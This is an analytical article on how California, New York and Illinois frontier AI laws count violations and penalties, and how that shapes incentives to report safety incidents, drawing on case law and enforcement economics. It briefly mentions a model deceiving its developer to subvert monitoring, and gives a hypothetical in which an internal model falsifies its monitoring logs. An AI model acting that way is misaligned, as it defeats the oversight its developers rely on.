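# How the Counting of Violations Affects Whether Frontier AI Developers Report Safety Incidents

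## What frontier AI laws require developers to report and what they penalise

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the companies training the largest AI models to report serious safety incidents to the state. Each state's attorney general can seek a fine from the bigger companies for every violation, and none of the three laws caps the total. A company that finds an incident has to report it, and the report may lead officials to discover that the company had already broken other rules, for example by skipping a check it had publicly promised to make or by describing its safeguards misleadingly. Each of those breaches can carry its own fine. Fines that add up with each violation could therefore make a company reluctant to report, but without them the penalty for staying silent might be too small for a very rich company to care about.

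A civil penalty is money that a company must pay the state for breaking a regulatory law, without a criminal conviction. With a per-violation penalty, legislators set the maximum for each violation, and the total depends on how many violations a court counts. Aggregate exposure is the largest total a company could face after that count, such as $6 million for six violations at up to $1 million each. An underlying violation is a breach that existed before any duty to report arose, such as a skipped check. A reporting violation is a failure to report the incident fully and on time. When a company discovers an incident, it can no longer undo its underlying violations, but it can still avoid a reporting violation by filing a full report on time.

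### Who must report, and how fast

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's wording closely. The Illinois General Assembly followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

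All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Summaries of the laws' thresholds can be wrong. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, attributes a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a threshold of 100 casualties to New York's law. Neither figure is in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which matches California's law on both points.

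The event that a developer must report is a "critical safety incident", and the definition is the same in all three states. It covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
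- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Under these definitions, a thief who copies a model's weights and hurts nobody has not caused a critical safety incident. Deception is the only one of the four situations that a developer might have to report before anyone has been harmed.

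The deadlines differ more than the definitions do. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours. A Californian developer could also argue that it had not "discovered" an incident while its engineers were still working out what had happened. That argument is much weaker in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours run from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

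The developer reports the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short plain description. Through the official reporting channels, it also states whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to name the cause or list the rules it broke. Any self-incrimination comes later, when the developer answers questions about the description. New York may eventually ask for more, because its legislators allowed the new Department of Financial Services office that receives the reports to consider requesting information after an incident as well.

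Lawyers' accounts leave some doubt about when the Illinois duty to report incidents begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client alert, includes incident reporting in a long list of duties that opens with the date January 1, 2028, which a reader could easily take to apply to the whole list. The comparison table in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 2027 for "disclosure", 2028 for the safety framework and the audit, and no date for incident reports. Levi and colleagues say the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and give the 2028 date only for the framework and the audit.

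The text of the act supports the earlier date. The subsections on the framework and the audit each specify a 2028 start, but the section on incident reporting specifies none, so the duty to report begins when the act takes effect, on January 1, 2027. The penalty clause has no delayed start either. The agency's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 1, 2029, two years after the act takes effect, whereas California and New York each allowed one year. This is weak evidence for the later date, because a longer deadline for the agency does not postpone the developers' duty.

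In early December 2026, then, only California's reporting duty is in force, and the other two begin within the month.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
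| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reporting duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who faces the main penalties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each subsequent one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each subsequent one |
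| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Aggregate cap | None | None | None |
| Disclosure credit | None | None | None |

All three states let officials designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. If officials do so, a developer could meet its state reporting duty by declaring its intent to follow the federal standard and then following it. If it declares that intent but falls short of the standard, it would violate the state law.

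### The acts that carry a fine

In California, a large frontier developer is liable to a penalty if it fails to publish or send a document that the act requires, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident as required, or fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. New York's clause, now codified as *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists the same four violations. Illinois also penalises failing to have the annual independent audit that its act requires from 2028.

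Underlying violations are most likely to come from the framework, a document in which the company describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Its ten headings include the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company chooses most of the content, but once it publishes the document, it can be fined for breaking the promises in it. A company that makes many detailed promises therefore has more promises it could break.

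None of these lists includes the incident itself, such as a model escaping control or injuring someone. A company that kept every promise in its framework, made no misleading statement and reported on time would owe nothing under these acts, however serious the incident. It might still owe a great deal under other laws, which all three acts leave in place. An incident can lead to penalties under these acts because it triggers a reporting deadline that the company might miss, and because it draws attention to any earlier violations.

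Suppose that engineers at a large developer find that a model used for the company's own research has been falsifying the logs that its monitoring depends on, seriously enough to meet the definition of a safety incident. The company's framework promised that staff would review a sample of those logs every week, but nobody had done so for two months. The company had also told the state that its monitoring was working, in one of the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send about every three months. The missed reviews are a breach of the framework. The claim in the summary may be a misleading statement, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, which is a defence under the acts. That defence might well have succeeded for a claim made before the discovery. It would not protect a company that knew about the falsified logs and repeated the claim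 in its next summary, so a company that conceals an incident can commit further violations besides failing to report it.

A late report seems to be finable in the same way as no report at all, because the clauses penalise a failure to report "as required" and the deadline is one of the requirements. The maximum fine is no lower for a company that files a day late. The only adjustment is that the amount should depend on the severity of the violation, so the attorney general and the court would have to distinguish late reports from missing ones. The clauses also do not require proof that the company meant to break the rule.

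The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Earlier versions of the laws had higher maximums. California's was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), a copy of New York's clause before the amendment, also gives $10 million. A large developer that failed to report one incident in all three states would face at most $3 million if each state counted a single violation and the developer had no earlier ones. Earlier violations in New York and Illinois would raise the maximum to $7 million. The total could be much larger only if states counted the failure as more than one violation.

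California requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. The same is true in New York and Illinois. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must therefore report a critical safety incident, but it faces no fine under these clauses if it does not. Penalties cannot accumulate for such a company, so any incentive to report must come from outside these clauses.

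### What the penalty clauses leave open

The penalty clauses set no aggregate cap for a single event, a related series of violations or a year, and they don't define what counts as one violation. Legislators in New York and Illinois did choose a unit for one lesser offence. A large developer that operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file (a registration form naming its owners and contacts) faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day of the failure, which the agency can impose itself after a hearing. The million-dollar penalties have no such daily rate. A developer's lawyers would surely point to that contrast if an attorney general tried to count a month without reporting as thirty violations.

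The acts also provide no credit for self-disclosure. A company that finds that it missed log reviews, tells the state and fixes the problem faces the same statutory maximum for that breach as one whose employees exposed it. An attorney general may decide not to sue or may settle for less, and a court might treat prompt disclosure as relevant to severity. But the acts guarantee none of this, so the company cannot count on it when deciding whether to file.

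In New York and Illinois, the maximum total penalty also depends on the meaning of "subsequent violation", which neither legislature defined. On the wider reading, it means any violation after the first, even if the attorney general brings them all in one lawsuit. Four violations would then carry penalties of up to $10 million, with up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each of the others. On the narrower reading, familiar from rules on repeat offenders, a violation is subsequent only if the company has already paid a penalty or lost a case over an earlier one. The same four violations would then carry penalties of up to $4 million, as they would in California. The wording slightly favours the wider reading, since neither clause mentions an earlier judgment. The purpose of a higher rate supports the narrower one, because a company caught for the first time has not ignored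 a previous warning. It is also unclear whether the earlier violation must be of the same kind. No court has interpreted either clause yet, because both take effect on January 1, 2027.

A reporting violation always comes after the underlying violations that the incident would reveal. If "subsequent" means later, as in the wider reading, a company with one underlying violation that conceals the incident would add a violation at the $3 million rate, while a company with no earlier violations would add one at the $1 million rate for the same concealment. The higher rate would also apply to a company's second and third underlying violations, which an honest report may reveal.

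### Who sees the reports

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so members of the public cannot obtain them through a records request. California's reporting portal takes confidential submissions from both developers and the public (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting*). Officials may share reports within government, and CalMatters (2025) noted that the copies sent to California's legislators and governor may be redacted to protect what companies characterise as trade secrets. The public will get anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

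The exemption from public disclosure keeps incident reports from journalists, competitors and the public, which protects a company's reputation and secrets. It does much less to protect the company from fines, because none of the three acts stops the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the penalty, from using a report to start a case. In Illinois, the developer must send its report directly to the attorney general. In New York, the office that receives the report must consider passing it to the attorney general. In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which may forward it to appropriate state agencies, and the act refers to the attorney general as another official who may transmit such reports.

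The state can also learn of an unreported incident from members of the public, who can file reports, or from employees. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger, and they require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out. From 2028 Illinois will also have auditors, but the act limits the audit to compliance with its section on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements, and incident reporting is in a different section. Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues both describe the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the act. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own plan for handling incidents might still find one that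 the company never reported.

### The European Union's fines

The European Union's AI Act also obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it limits fines differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Exchange rates aside, California's attorney general would have to prove about 600 violations at the maximum rate to reach a similar sum.

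The European ceiling on fines does not rise with the number of infringements. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement in setting the fine, so a long silence would increase the amount, up to a fixed limit. The article does not specify whether two separate decisions in the same year could each impose a fine of up to 3 per cent. Its conditions are stricter in one respect, since the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must also take account of a provider's commitments under a code of practice, but the article offers no specific reduction for a company that comes forward voluntarily. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

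The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' obligations began to apply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves fines for cases where those discussions are not enough.

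## How one event can count as one violation or hundreds

Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine stays the same however many infringements the Commission finds. In California, New York and Illinois, the maximum rises with each violation, so what a developer might owe depends on what counts as one violation, which lawyers call the unit of violation. Legislators sometimes define the unit themselves, for example by making each day of a breach a separate violation. The three states' frontier AI laws do not define it, so the attorneys general who bring the cases and the judges who hear them must decide.

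An attorney general could argue for any of these units:

- the event, with one violation for each duty that the company broke in a single episode;
- the document, with one violation for each report or statement that was missing, late or false;
- the day, with a new violation each day the breach continues;
- the model, with one violation for each model that the company ran in breach of its duties;
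- the person affected, with one violation for each person whom the company harmed or misled.

An attorney general could also combine units. Counting each model on each day as a separate violation would produce a much larger total than counting only models or only days.

### One invented event and four totals

Suppose a large developer runs three frontier models and has promised, in its published framework, to run a security check on all of them. A software update switches the check off, and nobody notices for 90 days. Then one of the models gets out of the company's control and injures someone, which is a critical safety incident, and the company files its report 40 days after the deadline. The missing check is an underlying violation, and the late report is a reporting violation.

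| Unit | Missing check | Late report | Total violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 1 | 1 | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Model | 3 | 1 | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |
| Calendar day | 90 | 40 | 130 | $130 million | $388 million |
| Model and day | 270 | 40 | 310 | $310 million | $928 million |

The last column uses the wider reading of "subsequent violation". Under the narrower reading, a first-time offender would face the same figures in the other two states as in California.

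All of these figures are maximums. The actual penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so one judge could count 310 violations and impose $1,000 for each, for a total of $310,000, while another could count two and impose the full $2 million. But the count still sets the maximum penalty. A penalty of $310 million would be about 1.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 62 per cent for one at the $500 million threshold.

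### How courts count when the statute is silent

The closest precedent for a late incident report is a case about foreign bank accounts. Americans with more than $10,000 in such accounts must report them each year on a government form, and the maximum penalty for an accidental failure was $10,000 per violation. Alexandru Bittner, a dual citizen of Romania and the United States, learned of this duty in 2011 and filed five years of forms late, covering 272 accounts. The government treated each account as a violation and demanded $2.72 million, while Bittner argued that each late form was one violation and that he could owe at most $50,000. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Bittner.

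Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, started with the section that created the duty, which required people to file reports and did not contain the word "account". A person either files a report that meets the requirements or does not, and the number of mistakes in it does not affect whether a violation has occurred. Congress had tied penalties to accounts in a neighbouring clause on certain deliberate violations, so the majority inferred that it had left accounts out of the clause at issue on purpose. The government's own letters and instructions had warned people of a single $10,000 penalty for failing to file.

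The majority also noted that the government's way of counting would produce odd results. Someone with $10 million in one unreported account would face a $10,000 penalty, while someone with $10,001 spread over a dozen accounts would face $120,000. The reports were meant to alert investigators that they might need to look further, and a late report still does that. Gorsuch saw no sign that Congress wanted to collect as much as possible for every mistake.

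Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, argued from the same words that each relationship with a foreign bank triggers the duty to report, so each missing account deprives the government of information it asked for. She also thought it natural that someone who breaks the law many times should pay more. Her argument is reasonable, and it lost by one vote.

A footnote in the majority opinion left open whether someone who misses the deadline and then files an inaccurate report commits one violation or two. The justices did not need to decide, because either way they were counting violations per report, not per account. The same question could easily arise with AI incidents.

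Eleven days before that decision, the Illinois Supreme Court had reached a much larger count in a case about fingerprints. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act forbids companies from collecting or passing on people's biometric data without their written consent, and people can sue for a set sum per violation. Latrina Cothron worked for the burger chain White Castle, which required her to scan her fingerprint to open her pay stubs and use a computer. According to Midpage's summary of *Cothron v. White Castle System* (2023), she alleged that the company did not get her consent until 2018, although the law took effect in 2008. The court had to decide whether she had one claim, dating from the first scan, or a new claim with every scan.

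Four of the seven justices counted every scan as a violation because, under the statute's plain language, "such violations occur with every scan or transmission" (quoted in Nixon Peabody, *Certain BIPA claims accrue with each collection*, 2023). White Castle had estimated that this reading could cost it up to $17 billion. The majority acknowledged the estimate but held that the wording required the result anyway (Jaworski and Herman, *Each Scan an Accrual*, 2023). These were damages for employees, whereas penalties under the AI acts are payable to the state, but the question of how to count violations is the same.

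The Illinois legislature changed the rule in August 2024. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's biometric data by the same method commits one violation rather than one per scan, and that person can recover at most once. Two years later, the legislature passed the state's frontier AI act, which sets a maximum penalty "per violation", and again did not define "violation".

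California's courts have the most experience counting violations, because the state's laws against unfair competition and false advertising allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation but don't define a violation. In a 1973 case against door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the California Supreme Court counted one violation per customer, however many lies the salesman told that customer. Judges have since chosen the unit to suit the case. In 2017 a state appeal court accepted counting violations by the day in a case about misleading price comparisons on the shopping site Overstock.com.

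The largest of these counts came in a case about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant that Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon sold with instructions and marketing that understated its risks. The trial judge found 153,351 violations of the unfair competition law and 121,844 of the false advertising law, and imposed $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of nearly $344 million. The company challenged both the verdict and the count in *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in April 2022. It objected in particular to the judge's counting each conversation between a sales representative and a doctor, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, from a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, argued that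 where advertising is a process, courts should count the consumers it was aimed at, not the communications.

The appeal judges struck out 33,565 violations, worth about $42 million, for sales talks, sponsored meals and health fairs. NAAG explained that the state had not proved that what the representatives said was likely to deceive doctors. The judges upheld the other 241,630 violations and about $302 million in penalties. The company reduced its penalty by challenging the evidence for some violations, but the judges still allowed communications to be counted by the thousand.

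The Clean Water Act, a federal pollution law, raises the problem in another form, because Congress did set its penalties by the day. The maximum was $25,000 per day for each violation at the time of the main cases, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $68,445 by 2025, according to a court complaint published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025). But a factory's permit usually limits both its daily discharge of pollution and its monthly average. Exceeding the monthly average is not a violation on any particular day, so judges had to decide how many days to charge for.

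A federal appeal court gave the strictest answer in a case against a Virginia meatpacker, holding that a breach of a monthly average limit could count as a breach on every day of the month. It upheld a total penalty of $1,285,322 (*Chesapeake Bay Found. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd*, 1986, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter). The Supreme Court later set the decision aside for a different reason. Another federal appeal court, the Eleventh Circuit, counted the same way in *Atlantic States Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Tyson Foods, Inc* (1990). In a Clean Air Act case summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), the EPA claimed that an oil refiner's breach of a quarterly average limit for lead amounted to 90 days of violation, but the judge allowed only one day and a $10,000 penalty.

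In *United States of America v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation* (2004), the Third Circuit took a middle course. It held that exceeding a monthly average could count as a violation on every day of the month, but let the trial judge decide how many of those days deserved a penalty. The judges reasoned that a company can exceed a monthly average through one huge discharge, which penalties for breaking the daily limit may already have punished, or through a moderate excess every day, which those penalties would not cover. They found the statute so unclear that they sent their opinion to the EPA and the relevant committees of Congress and asked them to clarify the law.

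### Laws that limit the total for linked violations

Other legislators have avoided much of this by limiting the total fine. Under Article 83(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if a company deliberately or negligently breaks several provisions in the same or linked uses of personal data, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the gravest breach. A company that stored customer records insecurely and then told the regulator late about a leak could argue that the two breaches were linked and fell under a single ceiling. Regulators and companies can still dispute what is linked, but they are disputing whether there is one ceiling or two. The number of days or customers cannot push the total into the hundreds of millions unless the ceiling for a single breach is already that high.

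American legislators have sometimes used a different limit. Under the federal health privacy law, as set out in the U.S. Code, the top tier of penalties is $50,000 per violation, with a maximum of $1.5 million a year for all violations of an identical requirement. Thirty violations reach that limit, after which it does not matter whether a court counts patients or documents. Congress has also capped penalties for a related series of violations in some laws on cars and consumer products.

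### Limits that apply without a cap

Judges usually impose much less than the maximum. In the Allegheny Ludlum case, the steelmaker had 1,122 days of violations, which at $25,000 a day would have allowed a penalty of about $28 million. The trial judge imposed $8.2 million, and the appeal judges sent that back for recalculation. In the fingerprint case, as Inside Class Actions pointed out, the Illinois Supreme Court let trial judges decide how much to award, up to $5,000 per violation. The attorney general also has discretion, since a judge can penalise only the violations included in the lawsuit.

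The Clean Water Act lists factors for judges to weigh, including the company's good-faith efforts to comply and any past violations, but the AI acts mention only severity. A developer that accidentally skipped a check and corrected the mistake immediately would have to persuade the judge that these facts made the violation less severe.

Fair notice is the constitutional principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids and what penalty they risk. Gorsuch relied on it in the bank accounts case, together with the "rule of lenity", under which judges read an unclear penalty in favour of the person who would pay it. But the Congressional Research Service (2023) noted in *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties* that only one other justice joined that part of the opinion, so it is not binding. California's courts also tend to interpret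 public-protection laws broadly, which weighs against lenity. Johnson & Johnson argued that its penalties violated due process, but the appeal court upheld most of them. A frontier developer's argument would be somewhat stronger, because the AI acts have no precedent behind them, unlike those consumer laws, which had decades of it.

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution also bans excessive fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man who had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without making the declaration required for amounts over $10,000. The justices held that a forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, and that taking all of his cash, as the government wanted, would be. His offence, like a late incident report, was a failure to tell the government something, and the justices considered it fairly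 minor. A developer would certainly cite that case, although a court would probably see more harm in hiding a dangerous AI incident than in failing to declare lawful cash.

Two later rulings make the ban less useful to a large AI company. In a 2005 tobacco case, the California Supreme Court counted the defendant's ability to pay as a factor, and the companies with the most models and the longest records of operation can usually pay the most. In 2019, Colorado's Supreme Court considered a state agency's fines against a motel company for each day its workers' compensation insurance had lapsed, which came to about $841,000. The court held that the ban protects companies as well as individuals, but that courts should compare each day's fine, not the total, with the gravity of the offence. Courts in California, New York and Illinois do not have to follow Colorado. If they did, they would assess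 a $310 million total as 310 separate fines of $1 million, each of which might seem proportionate for a company with billions in revenue.

### The count a court would probably adopt

A court would probably count the late report in the invented event as one violation. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the codified version of SB 53, penalises a large developer that "fails to report an incident as required", and the event involved one incident. That duty is very close to the duty to file a form in Bittner's case. In all three states, a court could also infer that the reporting penalty isn't counted by the day, because neighbouring provisions explicitly are. New York and Illinois set a daily penalty for failing to register. In California, the neighbouring chapter covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and *Business and Professions Code § 22757.4*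 (2025) counts each day that a company breaks those labelling rules as "a discrete violation". Legislators amended that section in the same year they passed SB 53, so they could have used the same wording there.

The size of the penalty supports the same conclusion. Counting a late incident report by the day would create a daily maximum at least a thousand times the daily penalty for failing to register. Legislators would surely have mentioned so large a difference if they had intended it. Hiding a dangerous incident is far worse than failing to register, as a state's lawyers could point out, but that is a better argument for a high penalty per incident than for a daily one.

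The company could still commit a second violation if its late report contained a false statement that the good-faith defence did not cover, because the acts list false statements separately from failures to report.

The missing check is harder to count because the penalised act is failing to comply with the company's own framework, which may contain dozens of promises. The other penalised acts each concern something a court can count, such as a document, a statement or an incident. A court could treat compliance as all or nothing, as the Supreme Court treated Bittner's forms, and find one violation. But then a company that ignored its whole framework would face the same maximum penalty as one that forgot a single check, and a judge might well want to avoid that result. A natural alternative would be to count each broken promise, which gives one violation in the invented event, or three if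 the court reads the framework as making a separate promise about each model.

An Illinois court might go further, given that state's decision on fingerprint scans. If each scan without consent was a new violation, then each missed check could be one too. A promise to run the check weekly would produce 12 missed checks per model in 90 days, or 36 for the three models. With the late report, that makes 37 violations and a maximum of $109 million, with the higher rate applied to later violations. A company that promised to run a check "weekly" would therefore risk a larger count than one that promised to run it "regularly", even if both did the same thing in practice.

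Legislators in California and New York cut their maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, which also suggests that one event should count as only a few violations. New York's maximum for later violations had been $30 million, according to PYMNTS. Legislators who had just made such large cuts probably did not expect penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars for one episode. Someone could argue instead that a small amount per violation makes sense only if violations are numerous. Nothing in the acts rules that out, but judges would need clearer wording than "per violation" to justify a total in the hundreds of millions.

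Two to four violations therefore seems the most likely count for the invented event, with maximum penalties of $2 million to $4 million in California and $4 million to $10 million in the other two states. A larger count is most plausible in Illinois. The full count by model and day looks unlikely in any state, though Overstock and the Clean Water Act cases show that judges will count days when they have a reason to.

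### Why uncertainty about the count matters

A developer has 72 hours or 15 days to file its report, but a court might take years to decide how many violations occurred. Bittner learned in 2011 that he had to file but didn't find out the maximum penalty until 2023. A company's lawyers could honestly tell its managers that the likely maximum in California was $4 million and the worst case $310 million. Whether the managers report the incident may depend on which figure they focus on.

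An unlikely reading of the law can account for most of a company's estimated penalty, even when the estimate is careful. If the company's lawyers give a 95 per cent chance to a maximum of $4 million and a 5 per cent chance to one of $310 million, the average maximum is $19.3 million, and $15.5 million of that comes from the unlikely reading. The company would expect to pay less than the maximum in either case, but the possibility of a large count still raises its estimate several times over.

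Uncertainty also helps the attorney general in negotiations. A company facing even a small risk of a nine-figure penalty may settle for more than a court would have imposed, and a settlement leaves the legal question open for the next company. New York's new AI office can adopt rules to implement the act, so it could at least explain how it interprets the term, although only a court can decide the penalty. An attorney general could also publish a policy on counting violations.

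Some of this uncertainty may be useful before an incident, because a company that cannot rule out a very large penalty for a missing check has more reason to make sure the check is running. After an incident, the uncertainty is mostly about the penalty for the underlying violations, since failing to report would probably add only one more violation, with a known maximum penalty of $1 million or $3 million.

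## When reporting costs less than silence: the basic calculation

A developer that discovers an incident can report it and risk fines for the underlying violations, or stay silent and risk owing those fines later, plus another for not reporting. Which option costs less depends on the detection probability, the chance that an unreported violation comes to light some other way.

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, showed how to make such comparisons. He assumed that people decide whether to break a law much as they make other economic choices, and he meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery. If an offence earns someone an income Y and carries a probability p of a fine f, the expected income from it is Y − pf. The product pf is the expected penalty, the average paid by many offenders taking the same risk. Polinsky and Shavell (1998),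 in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25 per cent chance of detection. The expected penalty is $1,000, the same as for a $10,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance.

A government can therefore save money without weakening deterrence by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more, at least if offenders don't mind risk. But larger fines discourage confession. The expected cost of keeping quiet is $1,000 in both examples, so someone who confesses and pays in full loses $3,000 more than that with the $4,000 fine and $9,000 more with the $10,000 fine.

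### What someone who confesses should pay

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added confession to Becker's model. In their basic version, everyone can commit a harmful act, and the gain from it varies from person to person. An authority examines people at random, with probability p, and imposes a fine s on anyone it finds guilty. Without confessions, people commit the act if their gain is at least the expected fine, p·s.

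Kaplow and Shavell then let people confess after the act. Someone who confesses pays a fine r and avoids examination, while someone who stays silent pays s with probability p. A guilty person will confess if r is no more than p·s.

The best choice is to set r equal to p·s. If r is higher, nobody confesses. If it is lower, the act becomes cheaper than it was before, and more people commit it. When the two are equal, the act costs the same on average as it did without confessions, so exactly the same people commit it. But the authority no longer has to examine those who have confessed. (Kaplow and Shavell assume that people confess when the two costs are equal. A real authority would set r slightly lower to be safe.)

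Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 companies. It inspects a quarter of them, at $20,000 per inspection, and fines violators $400,000, so the expected penalty is $100,000. Suppose also that 200 companies break the rule because they gain more than $100,000 by doing so. The regulator now offers to reduce the fine to $100,000 for any company that confesses.

| | No confessions | Confession costs $100,000 |
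|---|---|---|
| Companies that break the rule | 200 | 200 |
| Companies that confess | 0 | 200 |
| Inspections | 250 | 200 |
| Cost of inspections | $5 million | $4 million |
| Fines collected | $20 million | $20 million |

The regulator saves $1 million because it inspects a quarter of the 800 companies that did not confess, instead of a quarter of all 1,000. Deterrence and fine revenue don't change. If confessing cost $150,000, every violator would stay silent and the saving would disappear. If it cost $60,000, companies that stood to gain between $60,000 and $100,000 would start breaking the rule.

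In this example, a company that confesses pays 75 per cent less than one the regulator catches. In general the reduction has to be s·(1 − p), so it should be large when detection is unlikely and small when it is likely. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the reduction for a suspect who confesses should be large when the police have little evidence and shrink as they gather more. They thought that actual reductions were often too modest to make confession worthwhile. The frontier AI acts do not guarantee any reduction.

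The fine for silence should be as high as possible, because every violator confesses and so nobody pays it unless the regulator makes a mistake. A high fine lets the regulator deter violations with fewer examinations. But handling confessions costs money, and in the example the scheme stops saving money if each payment costs the regulator more than about $6,700 to process, because it now collects from all 200 violators instead of the 50 it would have caught.

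Companies might also confess to something minor to hide something worse. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to several acts of different severity and let the authority examine people who have confessed. The authority most often examines people who admit nothing, and never examines those who admit the worst act, since they have nothing left to hide. Lying carries the highest penalty. An incident report under the state AI acts need not name a broken rule, so officials would have good reason to investigate further.

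Arun Malik independently studied the same question in a 1993 paper on pollution. Heyes's (2000) survey, *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, explains that in Malik's model inspections can give the wrong answer and penalties are costly to impose. If companies have to report, the regulator can inspect them less often but must penalise them more often. Whether requiring reports is worthwhile overall depends partly on whether inspections or penalties cost more.

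Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, also counted the value of repairing the damage. Companies that report a violation always clean up when the benefit justifies the cost, while silent companies clean up only if the authority catches them. For an AI developer, cleaning up would mean fixing the fault that let a model escape control, which could matter far more to the public than the fine.

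### Adding the number of violations

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, silence and confession each have a single price. Under the state AI acts, both prices depend on how many violations a court counts. The following extension of their model is this reference's own working, and it uses seven quantities:

- m is the number of underlying violations that a report would reveal;
- k is the number of violations counted for staying silent;
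- f is the fine for each violation;
- a is the share of the fines for underlying violations that the company still pays after reporting, from 0 (full immunity) to 1 (no reduction);
- p is the detection probability;
- R is the other costs of reporting, such as legal bills and delayed products;
- S is the other costs if the incident comes to light anyway, such as lost customers.

A company that reports pays a·m·f in fines, plus R. A company that stays silent has a probability p of paying fines for all m + k violations, plus S. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

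a·m·f + R < p·[(m + k)·f + S]

On paper, a is 1 under the acts, but a company could reasonably expect it to be lower, because officials may not find or pursue every violation.

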